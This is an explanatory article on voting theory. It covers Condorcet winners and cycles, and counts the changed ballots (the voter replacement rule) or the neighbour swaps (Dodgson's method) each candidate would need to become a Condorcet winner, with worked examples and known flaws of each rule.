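# Electing the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner: counting the vote changes each candidate needs

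## What is a Condorcet winner, and when is there none?

In an election for a single office, a Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every rival one against one, by majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher who based his 1785 theory of elections on such contests. Most elections probably have a Condorcet winner, but some do not because majority preferences can form a cycle: a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Voting theorists have proposed dozens of ways to choose a winner in that situation. One is to elect the candidate who would need the fewest vote changes to become a Condorcet winner.

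### Ballots, contests and margins

On a ranked ballot, a voter lists the candidates from best to worst. The ballot ABCD ranks A first, then B, C and D. Real elections often let voters tie some candidates or leave them off, but the examples here assume complete rankings without ties to keep the arithmetic simple.

A ranked ballot contains a vote in every two-candidate race. A voter who ranks the candidates ABCD supports B against D, even though A is their favourite. Officials can therefore count every head-to-head contest from a single set of ballots. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 contests, so three candidates give three contests and four give six.

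To find the margin of X over Y, count the voters who prefer X to Y and subtract those who prefer Y to X. X beats Y if the margin is positive, and they tie if it is zero. If k of n voters rank X above Y, the margin is k − (n − k), or 2k − n. The margins in an election are therefore all even if the number of voters is even and all odd if it is odd, so ties are impossible with an odd number of voters. A voter who switches sides in a contest changes its margin by two.

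### Why elect the Condorcet winner?

Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give the standard definition, in which a Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other candidate. An election can have at most one, since two would each have to beat the other. A *weak* Condorcet winner beats or ties every other candidate, and an election can have several.

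Anyone whom more than half the voters rank first is a Condorcet winner. The interesting elections are those in which nobody has such a majority. Barnett's *The French Connection* translates Condorcet's own example, in which 60 voters choose among three candidates. A is the first choice of 23 voters, B of 19 and C of 18, so A wins if only first choices count. But suppose that all 23 of A's supporters prefer C to B, all 19 of B's supporters prefer C to A, and C's supporters prefer B to A by 16 to 2. Then A loses to C by 37 to 23 and to B by 35 to 25. C also beats B, by 41 to 19, and is therefore the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first places.

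If anyone other than the Condorcet winner C held office, a majority of voters would prefer C and could act together to replace the incumbent with C. Brandt and colleagues give this reason for choosing Condorcet winners, and it concerns stability as much as fairness.

Foley and Maskin (2025), a constitutional lawyer and an economist, base their case for electing the Condorcet winner on majority will, compromise and the problem of spoilers. Their example has three groups of voters: 45% rank Red first, Purple second and Blue last; 25% rank Purple, Red, Blue; and 30% rank Blue, Purple, Red. Purple beats Red by 55% to 45% and Blue by 70% to 30%. Yet Red wins if only first choices count, and also wins a runoff between the two leaders. Without Blue on the ballot, Purple would beat Red even if no voter changed their preference between the two. Red's victory therefore depends on the presence of Blue,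 who would lose to either rival one against one. Their real-world example is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. Nick Begich would have beaten both Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola one against one, but Peltola won under instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places.

Voting theorists call a rule Condorcet-consistent if it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, reports that some people consider this property politically necessary because ordinary citizens care about it. The evidence offered is the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, where instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner and the city's voters soon repealed it. One city's repeal is weak evidence of what voters in general want, but it suggests that some voters notice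 when a Condorcet winner loses.

Not everyone accepts that a Condorcet winner should always be elected. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, D by 14 to 7 and B by 11 to 10. But B also beats A by 13 to 8, and all 21 voters prefer B to D. Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary, would add up each candidate's votes across the three contests, which gives B 44 and C 38. On his view, B's much stronger record against the other candidates should outweigh a one-vote loss to C. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Donald Saari side with Borda, while Mathias Risse and Steven Brams side with Condorcet, and the dispute remains open. Condorcet consistency also has a drawback. As Brandt and colleagues recount, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that when there are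 at least four candidates and enough voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule has some elections in which a voter gets a better result by staying at home.

This disagreement affects the case for electing the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner. Someone who agrees with Borda thinks that being a Condorcet winner should not decide an election, and so has little reason to care which candidate comes closest to being one.

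### When majorities run in a circle

Three voters are enough to leave an election without a Condorcet winner.

| Ballot | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Result | A wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 | C wins 2–1 |

This is a Condorcet cycle. Each of the three voters has a consistent ranking, but a different pair of voters makes up each majority, so the majority preferences need not form a consistent ranking. The ballots are also symmetric among the candidates, so a rule that treats candidates alike can only declare a three-way tie.

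*Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All* (Darlington, 2016) describes a village choosing among three sites for a new park: one good for watching birds, one for picnics, and one for sports. The bird lovers would rather picnic than play sports, the picnickers would rather play sports than watch birds, and the sports players would rather watch birds than picnic. If the groups are about equal in size, every site loses to another by roughly two to one.

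In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that a cycle cannot arise when the candidates stand on a line, say from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from that voter's favourite in either direction. Foley and Maskin give the short proof, which starts with the median voter, whose favourite is X. Against any rival to the right of X, everyone whose favourite is X or lies to the left of X prefers X, and those voters are more than half. The same goes for rivals on the left, so X beats everybody. The three-voter cycle doesn't contradict this result, because A, B and C are each somebody's last choice, whereas with three candidates on a line the middle one is nobody's last choice. Real electorates never fit this pattern exactly, but they apparently come close enough that cycles are rare in the elections researchers have checked.

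Condorcet knew about cycles. Barnett translates a second example with the same 60 voters and the same first choices, 23 for A, 19 for B and 18 for C. Only the lower rankings differ, and now 33 of the 60 voters prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. The three results contradict one another, so Condorcet advised setting aside the weakest majority, here A's over B, and following the other two. B is then better than C and C is better than A, so B wins.

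In a three-candidate cycle each candidate loses exactly once, so setting aside the weakest majority means ignoring the smallest defeat, which here is B's loss by 6 (A lost by 10 and C by 24). Condorcet's instruction is unambiguous for three candidates, and Brandt and colleagues note that many modern rules agree with it in that case. It is ambiguous for four or more, because Condorcet wrote in one place of starting from the largest majorities and in another of deleting the smallest ones, and gave no worked example of the deletions. The Victorian mathematician Isaac Todhunter complained that the "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel" in his mathematical reading.

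### An election with nine voters

The difficulties begin with four candidates, and one small election can illustrate most of them. *The case for minimax-TD* (Darlington, 2023) discusses the following nine ballots, which come from *Minimal voting paradoxes* (Brandt, Matthäus and Saile, 2022).

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABCD |
| 1 | ADBC |
| 3 | CDBA |
| 2 | DBCA |

The six head-to-head contests come out like this:

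| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 5–4 | 1 |
| C beats A | 5–4 | 1 |
| D beats A | 5–4 | 1 |
| B beats C | 6–3 | 3 |
| C beats D | 6–3 | 3 |
| D beats B | 6–3 | 3 |

For example, six voters rank B above C: the three ABCD voters, the ADBC voter and the two DBCA voters. The other three, who voted CDBA, rank C above B.

There is no Condorcet winner, since every candidate loses at least one pairwise contest. B, C and D form a cycle with wide margins. A loses to each of them by only 5 to 4, because four voters rank A first, more than for any other candidate, and the other five rank A last.

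A candidate who loses every head-to-head contest is a Condorcet loser. A candidate whom more than half the voters rank last is an absolute loser. Candidate A is both. Every absolute loser is also a Condorcet loser, because the majority who rank that candidate last prefer the opponent in every contest. But a Condorcet loser is not always an absolute loser, because a candidate can lose each contest to a different majority without most voters ranking that candidate last.

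Brandt and colleagues searched by computer for the smallest elections in which well-known voting rules give results that look like mistakes. They found that with four candidates, nine voters is the fewest with which minimax, a rule that compares candidates by the size of their worst defeat, can elect an absolute loser. Because the election was constructed to expose a flaw in a rule, it doesn't show how often such results occur, but it is still a fair test of what a rule's definition implies.

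The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. To find it by hand, Darlington starts with a candidate who won the most contests, adds anyone who beat that candidate, then adds anyone who beat a newcomer, and repeats this until there is no one left to add. In the nine-voter election, B, C and D tie for the most wins with two each, so we can start with B. D beat B, so D joins. C beat D, so C joins. Only B beat C, and B is already in. The Smith set is therefore B, C and D, all of whom beat A. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate.

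Condorcet's advice fails on these ballots. If we work down from the largest majorities, we start with three 6-to-3 results that contradict each other and are equally large, so we can't choose between them by size. If we work up from the smallest, we first discard A's three defeats. A, the candidate most voters like least, then has no defeats, and the cycle among the other candidates remains.

### Counting the changes

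Another option is to elect the candidate who would become a Condorcet winner with the fewest changes to the votes. A candidate who is already a Condorcet winner needs none, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent, and it applies to any number of candidates. Darlington calls the principle "minimum change" and considers it the most important single property a voting system can have. The first statement of the principle requires only the least change "in some reasonable sense", which can be measured in several ways. One can count the voters who would have to rewrite their ballots, exchanges of two neighbouring candidates on a ballot (as Charles Dodgson did), ballots to remove (as H. P. Young did), or new ballots to add. In the nine-voter election, A would have to reverse three results, each with a margin of one, while B, C and D would each have to reverse a single result with a margin of three.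 Which of the four is nearest to being a Condorcet winner depends on what counts as a change and how many contests one change can affect.

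## How many voters would have to change their ballots?

The most literal way to measure how far a candidate X is from being a Condorcet winner is to count the voters who would have to change their ballots. X's changed-ballot count is the smallest number of voters who could make X the Condorcet winner by changing their rankings in any way. X must strictly beat every rival. Each changed ballot counts once, whether the voter swaps two neighbouring candidates or reverses the whole ranking.

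### Moving the candidate to the top

To check whether a group of voters could make X the Condorcet winner by changing their ballots, it is enough to move X to first place on each of those ballots and leave the other candidates in their old order. Each of these voters then supports X against every rival, which is the most a ballot can do for X. If any other changes to the same ballots would make X the Condorcet winner, this change does too, because it gives X at least as much support in every contest. The search therefore only has to consider which voters change their ballots, and can ignore the other possible rankings, of which there are more than 3.6 million with ten candidates.

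When a rival, Y, beats X by d votes, changing a ballot can help X against Y only if that ballot ranks Y above X. Moving X to the top of such a ballot takes one vote from Y and gives it to X, which cuts the margin by two. After k such changes Y's margin is d − 2k, and X wins once that number is negative. The smallest k that works is half of d, rounded down, plus one. This number is X's *requirement* against Y. A defeat by 3 gives a requirement of 2, and a defeat by 4 gives a requirement of 3, because two changes would only produce a tie. If X and Y are tied, the requirement is 1, and if X already beats Y, it is 0.

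When X has several rivals, one changed ballot can count towards several requirements. A voter who ranks both Y and Z above X helps X against both by moving X to the top. The changed-ballot count is therefore the size of the smallest set of ballots that meets every requirement at once. If X's requirement against Y is 2, for example, at least two ballots in the set must originally rank Y above X.

The number of voters who must change their ballots is at least the largest number of changes X needs against any one opponent. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) gives an upper bound of half the number of voters, rounded down, plus one. If that many voters move X to the top, a majority ranks X first, so X beats every other candidate.

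### The nine voters again

In the nine-voter election from the previous section, three voters ranked the candidates ABCD, one ADBC, three CDBA and two DBCA. The counts are as follows.

| Candidate | Defeats | Requirement | Ballots that would help | Changed-ballot count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | by 1 to each of B, C and D | 1 against each | 3 CDBA, 2 DBCA | 1 |
| B | by 3 to D | 2 | 1 ADBC, 3 CDBA, 2 DBCA | 2 |
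| C | by 3 to B | 2 | 3 ABCD, 1 ADBC, 2 DBCA | 2 |
| D | by 3 to C | 2 | 3 ABCD, 3 CDBA | 2 |

A loses to all three rivals, but changing one ballot would reverse all three losses, because the five voters who don't rank A first rank A last. If one CDBA voter switched to ACDB, five of the nine voters would rank A first, so A would beat all three rivals. B, C and D each lose only once, so each needs only enough changed ballots to beat that one rival.

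By this measure, A is the closest to being a Condorcet winner, even though a majority of the voters rank A last. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because A is also one vote short of a majority of first places. A needs only one voter to change, but that voter has to move A from the bottom of the ballot to the top. B needs two voters, but each would only have to swap B with D, because D is directly above B on all six ballots that rank D higher. Someone who considers two such swaps a smaller change than one move from bottom to top would need a finer unit than the number of voters.

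### A shortcut and where it fails

The number of changes a candidate needs in each contest follows directly from the margins, but finding the smallest set of ballots that meets all these requirements takes some work. In his 2018 paper, Darlington uses the largest requirement as the answer, without finding that set. He defines a candidate's "vote change index" as the fewest vote changes that would make the candidate a Condorcet winner, and calculates it as the smallest whole number above half the biggest margin by which the candidate loses any contest.

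His example turns the village's dispute over its park into a mayoral election with 605 voters. Candidates A, B and C each favour a different site, and they form a cycle in which A and B each lose by 201 votes and C loses by 203. A fourth candidate, D, loses to each of them by one vote. The formula gives 101 changes each for A and B, 102 for C and 1 for D. These numbers are correct because A, B and C lose only one contest each, and any one of the 303 voters who rank D last could reverse all three of D's defeats by changing their ballot.

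Darlington states the formula for this example only, and it does not hold in general. Three ballots are enough to break it:

| Voter | Ballot | Rivals above X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PQXR | P and Q |
| 2 | RPXQ | R and P |
| 3 | QRXP | Q and R |

P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, all by 2 to 1. X loses to each of them, also by 2 to 1. Every candidate's largest defeat is therefore by one vote, and the shortcut gives everyone a count of 1. This is correct for P, Q and R. For example, P loses only to R, and voter 2 can reverse that result by moving P above R. But X needs two changed ballots, because one would be enough only if some voter ranked all three rivals above X, and no voter does. If voter 1 moves X to the top, X beats P and Q but still loses to R. Changing either of the other ballots instead would also leave X losing to one rival.

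The count has to be worked out from the ballots, because no formula based only on the margins can distinguish between elections with the same head-to-head results. If the ballots had been PQRX, XRPQ and QRPX, all six contests would have had the same vote totals as before. But X would have needed only one change, since X would already have had one first place and either of the other two voters could have supplied a second.

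With three candidates and an odd number of voters, the shortcut is safe. If X loses only one contest, the requirement in that contest is the whole answer. Suppose instead that X loses to both Y and Z, with requirements r and s. If there are n voters, (n − 1)/2 + r of them rank Y above X and (n − 1)/2 + s rank Z above X. These groups add up to more than n, so they must overlap, and the overlap contains at least r + s − 1 voters. That is never less than the larger of r and s. There are thus always enough voters with X in last place to meet both requirements together. (With an even number of voters there is one exception: the ballots YXZ and ZXY leave X tied with both rivals, and X needs two changes to win outright.)

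More candidates allow a wider gap. Suppose there are seven voters, numbered 1 to 7, and X has seven rivals. For each rival, the table lists the three voters who prefer X. The other four prefer the rival, so X again loses every contest by one vote.

| Rival | P | Q | R | S | T | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 5, 7 | 3, 4, 7 | 3, 5, 6 |

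Any two voters appear together in exactly one column. Voters 2 and 5, for example, both already prefer X to T, so if they move X to the top, X still loses to T. Every other pair has the same problem with some rival. X therefore needs three changed ballots, although the shortcut still gives one. Changing the ballots of voters 1, 2 and 4 would be enough, because no column contains all three.

The gap grows slowly, at least when all of X's defeats are by a single vote. Each rival who beats X is ranked above X on more than half the ballots, so some ballot must rank more than half of those rivals above X. Changing that ballot reverses their wins over X. The same argument then applies to the remaining rivals, until none are left. X needs at most two changes with four candidates, three with eight, four with sixteen, and one more for each further doubling.

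The error can also change the winner. Take six copies each of PQXR, RPXQ and QRXP, and add one XPQR ballot and one XRQP ballot, for a total of twenty voters. X loses to each rival by 12 to 8, while P, Q and R each lose once, by 13 to 7. By the shortcut, X needs three changes and the others need four, so X looks closest. But X needs three more votes against each of its three rivals, nine in all, and changing one ballot can gain it at most two. X therefore needs five changed ballots and is the furthest of the four from being a Condorcet winner. Minimax would still elect X, because it compares only largest defeats. This example is a counterexample to Darlington's statement that it is "reliably estimated" that the minimax winner needs the fewest vote changes, though the statement may well be true of nearly all real elections.

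### The voter replacement rule

The rule "elect the candidate who needs the fewest changed ballots" is simple, but it has neither an old name nor a long literature. In his 2016 paper, Darlington noticed that it was missing from his own list of 21 well-known systems, and guessed that this was because it is hard to compute.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2009) briefly described the rule in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, which studied how hard it is to work out whom to bribe to fix an election. In their model, a bribe buys the right to rewrite one voter's whole ballot. They observed that the number of bribes needed to make a candidate the Condorcet winner could serve as that candidate's score. They called this rule Dodgson′ because it resembles Dodgson's method with bribes in place of exchanges. They thought it might be more reasonable in practice than Dodgson's method, but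 advised a careful study of its properties before anyone used it.

The same rule emerged that year from the correction of a mistake. *On Distance Rationalizability of Some Voting Rules*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, works on a scheme that classifies voting rules by what counts as a consensus among the voters and how an election's distance from a consensus is measured. In 2008 Meskanen and Nurmi had claimed that Young's method results from taking the existence of a Condorcet winner as the consensus and the number of changed ballots as the distance. But Young's method counts removed ballots, not changed ones, and the two counts can favour different candidates.

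The conference paper described the changed-ballot rule as absent from the literature. By the 2010 version, Elkind and colleagues had found one brief earlier reference, in the bribery paper that Faliszewski had co-written. They called the rule the "voter replacement rule", but only "until a better name for it is found". They published the work in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2012, and the provisional name is still used.

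Their proof that the rule differs from Young's uses 29 voters and the same pattern as the three ballots above. With the candidates renamed to match, eight voters rank the candidates PQXR, eight QRXP and eight RPXQ, and the other five rank X first. Those five ballots are not quite symmetric among P, Q and R, but this makes little difference here.

| Candidate | Largest defeat | Changed ballots needed | Removed ballots needed |
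|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| P | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| R | 11 | 6 | at least 12 |

X loses every contest by 16 to 13, so it needs two more votes against each rival, or six in total. Each changed ballot can supply two of these votes, so X needs three changed ballots, and changing one of each kind is enough. The voter replacement rule therefore elects X, while Young's method elects P. The shortcut would give 2 instead of 3, although it happens to identify the right winner here.

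X does badly under removal because most of the ballots that hurt X against one opponent help X against another. Removing a PQXR ballot improves X's position against P and Q, but X loses a vote against R. If the voter moves X to the top instead, X gains against P and Q and loses nothing against R. Darlington points out that changing a ballot amounts to removing an opponent and adding a supporter, and concludes that counting changes should give results very similar to those of Young's method and minimax. The first point is correct, but similar rules can still elect different people, as they do with the 29 ballots.

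The classification also shows how the rule is related to better-known ones. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, a later article by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, lists many such pairings of a consensus with a distance. The table below shows four of them.

| Consensus to reach | Counting changed ballots | Counting exchanges of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter ranks the candidate first | Plurality | Borda |
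| The candidate is the Condorcet winner | Voter replacement | Dodgson |

In the top row, the goal is unanimity, so everyone who doesn't already rank the candidate first must change their ballot. The candidate with the most first places therefore needs the fewest changed ballots, and is also the plurality winner. If we count exchanges instead, lifting a candidate to the top of a ballot takes one exchange for every rival above them, and the candidate who needs the fewest in total is Borda's winner. The voter replacement rule counts changed ballots, as plurality does, but its goal is a Condorcet winner, which is much less demanding than unanimity.

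Every Condorcet-consistent rule elects the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner under some measure of distance, so being closest under some measure means little by itself. This follows from a theorem, recounted by Elkind and colleagues, that Campbell and Nitzan proved in 1986, building on earlier work by Lerer and Nitzan. For many rules the measure is wholly artificial, so Elkind and colleagues concentrate on measures that compare each voter's old and new ballots and then combine the differences across voters. Counting changed ballots and counting Dodgson's exchanges are both measures of this kind. The first treats the difference between two ballots as either zero or one, while Dodgson's also depends on how far the candidates have moved.

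## How does Dodgson's method count changes?

Under Dodgson's measure, moving a candidate from the bottom of a four-name ballot to the top counts as three changes, one for each candidate passed. The idea comes from *A Method of Taking Votes*, a pamphlet that Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, wrote for his colleagues in 1876, but the pamphlet does not contain the voting rule now named after him.

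### The 1876 pamphlet

Dodgson sat on the Governing Body of Christ Church, an Oxford college, which voted on academic appointments and once on the design of a new belfry. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, traces his thinking through three pamphlets. In December 1873 Dodgson recommended a points system much like Borda's. The college tried it, and a candidate named Becker came first with 48 points to Baynes's 47. Baynes then won a direct vote between the two, and the college elected him. By 1874 Dodgson had switched to one-against-one contests. The pages with Borda's method and some pages of Condorcet's book were still uncut in the Oxford library copies, so he seems to have reached both ideas on his own.

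The 1876 pamphlet describes a procedure for a meeting. Each elector first writes down one choice, which may be "no election". If more than half agree, the chairman puts that choice to the meeting. If not, everyone ranks all the options, and the chairman looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others one-on-one. If there is none because the majorities are "cyclical", the meeting debates further. If every option in the cycle beats every option outside it, someone moves to strike out the others, which reduces the contest to what is now called the Smith set.

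Changes are counted only at this point, when the chairman tells the meeting "how many alterations of votes each issue requires" to beat every other. Any elector may then alter his paper. If the alterations end the cycle, the voting goes on as before. If nobody will alter anything more and the cycle remains, there is no election. The count thus informs people who are about to reconsider their votes, and presumably helps them see where a small change of mind would settle the matter.

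Dodgson uses the count again later in the pamphlet, where he attacks two ways of forcing a result out of a cycle: electing the candidate with the most first choices, and repeatedly striking out the candidate with the fewest. His example against the second has 15 electors, of whom four vote ADBC, four BCDA, two CDAB, two CDBA, two DACB and one DBCA. D has only three first choices and is eliminated first, followed by C, and A then beats B by 8 to 7. But D's only pairwise loss was to C, by one vote, so D would have been the Condorcet winner if one BCDA elector had swapped C and D. By Dodgson's tally, A needs 6 changes, B 5, C 2 and D 1. He thinks it clear that D "ought to win".

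### Did Dodgson propose the rule?

Dodgson's method elects the candidate who needs the fewest exchanges. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra write in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, that this system "is what Dodgson himself defined". They also attribute to him the view that the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner should win.

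Several other scholars disagree. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, says that Dodgson "did not actually propose" the rule and used it only implicitly, to criticise other rules. McCabe-Dansted (2010), in *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity*, follows Tideman. Green-Armytage (2023), in *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis*, finds the score in the pamphlet but not the rule, which he traces to a 1973 paper by the mathematician Peter Fishburn. He calls the usual name misleading. Fishburn himself wrote in 1977 that the name might be a bit unfair, since Dodgson had proposed the count cautiously and as part of a more complex procedure.

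The pamphlet supports the sceptics. Dodgson says twice that a persistent cycle should lead to no election. His reason is that, under either of the methods he attacks, an elector who had not agreed to the method could appeal on the ground that the winner, A, had lost to B when the two were paired. He thinks this objection is fatal to both methods. Whenever there is a cycle, someone can make the same complaint whichever candidate wins, so the objection applies equally to electing the candidate with the lowest tally. His remark about D does show that he took a low tally as a sign of merit, so the handbook chapter is right that the measure is his, but he refused to let it decide an election.

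### Counting the swaps

Candidate X's *swap count*, which most authors call the Dodgson score, is the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates in voters' rankings that would make X the Condorcet winner, meaning that X strictly beats every rival. According to the handbook chapter, some researchers require only a weak Condorcet winner, but this makes no difference when the number of voters is odd.

Only swaps that move X upwards help, and each gains X one vote against one rival. X's requirement against a rival is the number of votes X must win over to beat that rival, so the swap count is at least the sum of X's requirements. It equals that sum if X can gain the votes without passing any other candidate. It is higher if, on too many ballots, a candidate X doesn't need to overtake is ranked between X and a rival X does need to overtake.

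(Dodgson's own tallies all equal the plain sum of the requirements. His examples therefore leave open whether he would have counted the extra swaps needed to get past a bystander, though he does describe the changes as interchanges of two neighbours.)

In the nine-voter election (three ABCD ballots, one ADBC, three CDBA and two DBCA), A needs one more vote against each rival. A can gain all three votes on a single CDBA ballot by moving past B, then D, then C, which takes three swaps. Fewer swaps wouldn't be enough, because each swap gains A only one vote against one rival.

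B, C and D each lose to one rival and must overtake that rival on two ballots. The rival is directly above the loser on all six ballots that rank the rival higher, so two swaps are enough for each candidate.

| Candidate | Sum of requirements | Swap count | Changed-ballot count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Dodgson's method therefore rejects A, the candidate who needs the fewest changed ballots, and leaves a three-way tie among the others. This looks like an improvement to anyone who thought it odd that A came closest to winning when five of the nine voters ranked A last.

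The improvement is not reliable. *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule* (Brandt 2009) reproduces an example by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi in which ten voters choose DABC, eight BCAD, seven CABD and four DCAB. D is last on 15 of the 29 ballots and loses every contest by 15 to 14. But D needs only one more vote against each rival, and three swaps on a single BCAD ballot provide all three. C needs four swaps, A five and B seven, so Dodgson's method elects D, an absolute loser whom a majority ranks last. The pamphlet's procedure has a safeguard that the modern rule lacks. Because A, B and C form a cycle and each of them beats D, the meeting would have considered a motion to strike D out before the chairman counted any changes.

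### How minor candidates raise the price

X needs a swap for every rival it has to pass, so the count depends on who else is standing. Darlington shows how much this can matter in an example with 25 voters and six candidates. Ten voters choose ABCDEF, eight BCDEFA and seven CDEFAB. Everyone ranks C above D, E and F, so those three are hopeless. Among the other three, A beats B by 9 votes, B beats C by 11 and C beats A by 5.

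| Candidate | Defeats | Swap count | Swap count without D, E and F | Changed-ballot count, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | by 5 to each of C, D, E and F | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| B | by 9 to A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | by 11 to B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A needs three more votes against C. On every ballot that ranks C above A, D, E and F come between them, and all three also beat A by 15 to 10. Each of the three voters who change must therefore move A up four places, which makes twelve swaps. Without these hopeless candidates, A is directly below C and needs only three swaps. (Darlington gives 7 instead of 6 for C in the smaller election, an error that doesn't affect the winner.) Dodgson's method therefore elects B from the full list and A from the short one. Adding D alone to the short list would also have made B the winner, because A would then need six swaps and B five.

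The pamphlet's provision for striking out options would not have helped A, because all six candidates belong to the Smith set. D, E and F lose badly to C, but they beat A, A beats B, and B beats C, D, E and F.

In Darlington's example, the low rankings of A are insincere. All 25 voters consider D, E and F the worst candidates, but B's and C's supporters rank A below them to stop A from winning, a tactic usually called burying. With sincere ballots, B's eight supporters would have voted BCADEF and C's seven would have voted CABDEF, and A would have won with three swaps. Burying works under Dodgson's method because each hopeless candidate placed above A can add to the number of swaps A needs. With more such candidates on the ballot, fewer voters need to bury A for the tactic to succeed.

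Burying A works only if both groups do it, which makes the example less alarming. If only B's eight supporters bury A, A still stands directly below C on the seven CABDEF ballots, and three swaps on those ballots are enough. The same holds if only C's seven supporters do it. Those seven would do better to vote sincerely, because joining in makes B win, and B is the serious candidate they like least.

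No dishonesty is needed for extra candidates to change the result. In a smaller example from Brandt, five voters choose ABC, four BCA and three CAB. A needs two swaps, B three and C four, so A wins. Now suppose that a near-copy of C enters and every voter ranks the newcomer just below C. A loses to both of them by 7 to 5 and has to pass both on two ballots, which takes four swaps. B still needs three and now wins. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. (Whether a swap between two near-identical candidates should count as a full change at all is a separate objection.)

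### Copying every ballot can change the winner

A voting rule is *homogeneous* if copying every ballot the same number of times never changes the winner. There seems to be no reason it should, since replacing each voter with three people who share that voter's opinions would leave the balance of opinion unchanged. Nurmi adds a practical worry that under a rule that isn't homogeneous, an assembly's decision can depend on how many representatives it has as well as on what they think.

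Dodgson's method fails this test, as Fishburn first observed in 1977. Brandt gives an example with twelve voters.

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | DCAB |
| 2 | BCAD |
| 2 | CABD |
| 2 | DBCA |
| 2 | ABCD |
| 1 | ADBC |
| 1 | DABC |

A loses only to C, by 8 to 4. To beat C, A needs seven votes, three more than it has. C is directly above A on eight ballots, so A can gain those votes with three swaps. D loses to A by 7 to 5 and ties with both B and C, so it needs two more votes against A and one more against each of B and C, which takes four swaps in all. B and C also need four swaps each, so A wins with the fewest.

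Tripling every ballot gives 36 voters, so a majority is 19. A loses to C by 24 to 12 and needs seven more votes. D loses to A by 21 to 15 and needs four more, but still needs only one vote to break each of its two ties. D wins with a swap count of 6, compared with 7 for A and 8 each for B and C.

The reversal happens because turning a tie into a win takes one extra swap per contest, however many copies of the ballots there are. With k copies of every ballot, A needs 2k swaps to tie with C and one more to win, or 2k + 1 in total. D needs k swaps to tie with A and then one more against each of three rivals, or k + 3 in total. A needs fewer swaps with one copy (3 against 4), both need 5 with two copies, and D needs fewer from three copies onwards. D's defeat is half as large as A's in every case, but in the small election the three tie-breaking swaps outweigh that advantage.

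The defect therefore matters most in small committees, the setting Dodgson had in mind. In a large electorate, a few tie-breaking votes will seldom change which candidate has the lowest count.

### Moving the winner up can make it lose

*Monotonicity* requires that a winner still win when some voters move it up their ballots without reordering the other candidates. Tideman calls this non-negative responsiveness. Fishburn regarded violations as rather serious, since more support should not hurt a candidate. Darlington also objects for a political reason, because losers who learn that a rule can violate monotonicity could use that fact to challenge a result.

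Fishburn proved that Dodgson's method is monotonic with up to three candidates, and found an example with four candidates and 43 voters in which it is not monotonic.

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 15 | CADB |
| 9 | BDCA |
| 9 | ABDC |
| 5 | ACBD |
| 5 | BACD |

A beats B and D comfortably but loses to C by 24 to 19. C is directly above A on all 24 of the ballots that prefer C, so swapping the two on three of those ballots would give A a 22 to 21 win. A's swap count is therefore 3.

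C loses only to B, by 23 to 20, and needs two more votes to beat it. All 23 ballots that rank B above C put another candidate between them, D on eighteen and A on the other five. Each extra vote therefore takes two swaps, and C's count is 4. B's count is 8 and D's is far higher, so A has the lowest count and wins.

Suppose now that two of the BACD voters raise A and vote ABCD. A gains two votes against B, whom A was already beating, and none against C, so A still needs three swaps. But A no longer stands between B and C on those two ballots, so C can pass B with one swap on each, and C's count falls from 4 to 2. C now wins, although the only change was that two voters raised A.

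The voter replacement rule cannot fail in this way. Raising A never increases the number of ballots that A needs, and it never reduces the number that anyone else needs, because it gives no other candidate a vote. Dodgson's method can fail because it also depends on which candidates are ranked between two others on a ballot, so a popular candidate ranked there can increase the number of changes a rival needs.

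### Repairs

In 1977, Fishburn proposed one fix for the homogeneity problem, which McCabe-Dansted calls Dodgson Clone. It lets ballots be divided, so that half a ballot can move a candidate up while the other half stays the same, and it requires X to become only a weak Condorcet winner. Requiring a strict win would leave no minimum number of swaps, because X could always win by a smaller margin with fewer swaps. An equivalent procedure is to copy all the ballots k times, count the swaps needed to make X a weak Condorcet winner, divide by k, and take the lowest result over all values of k.

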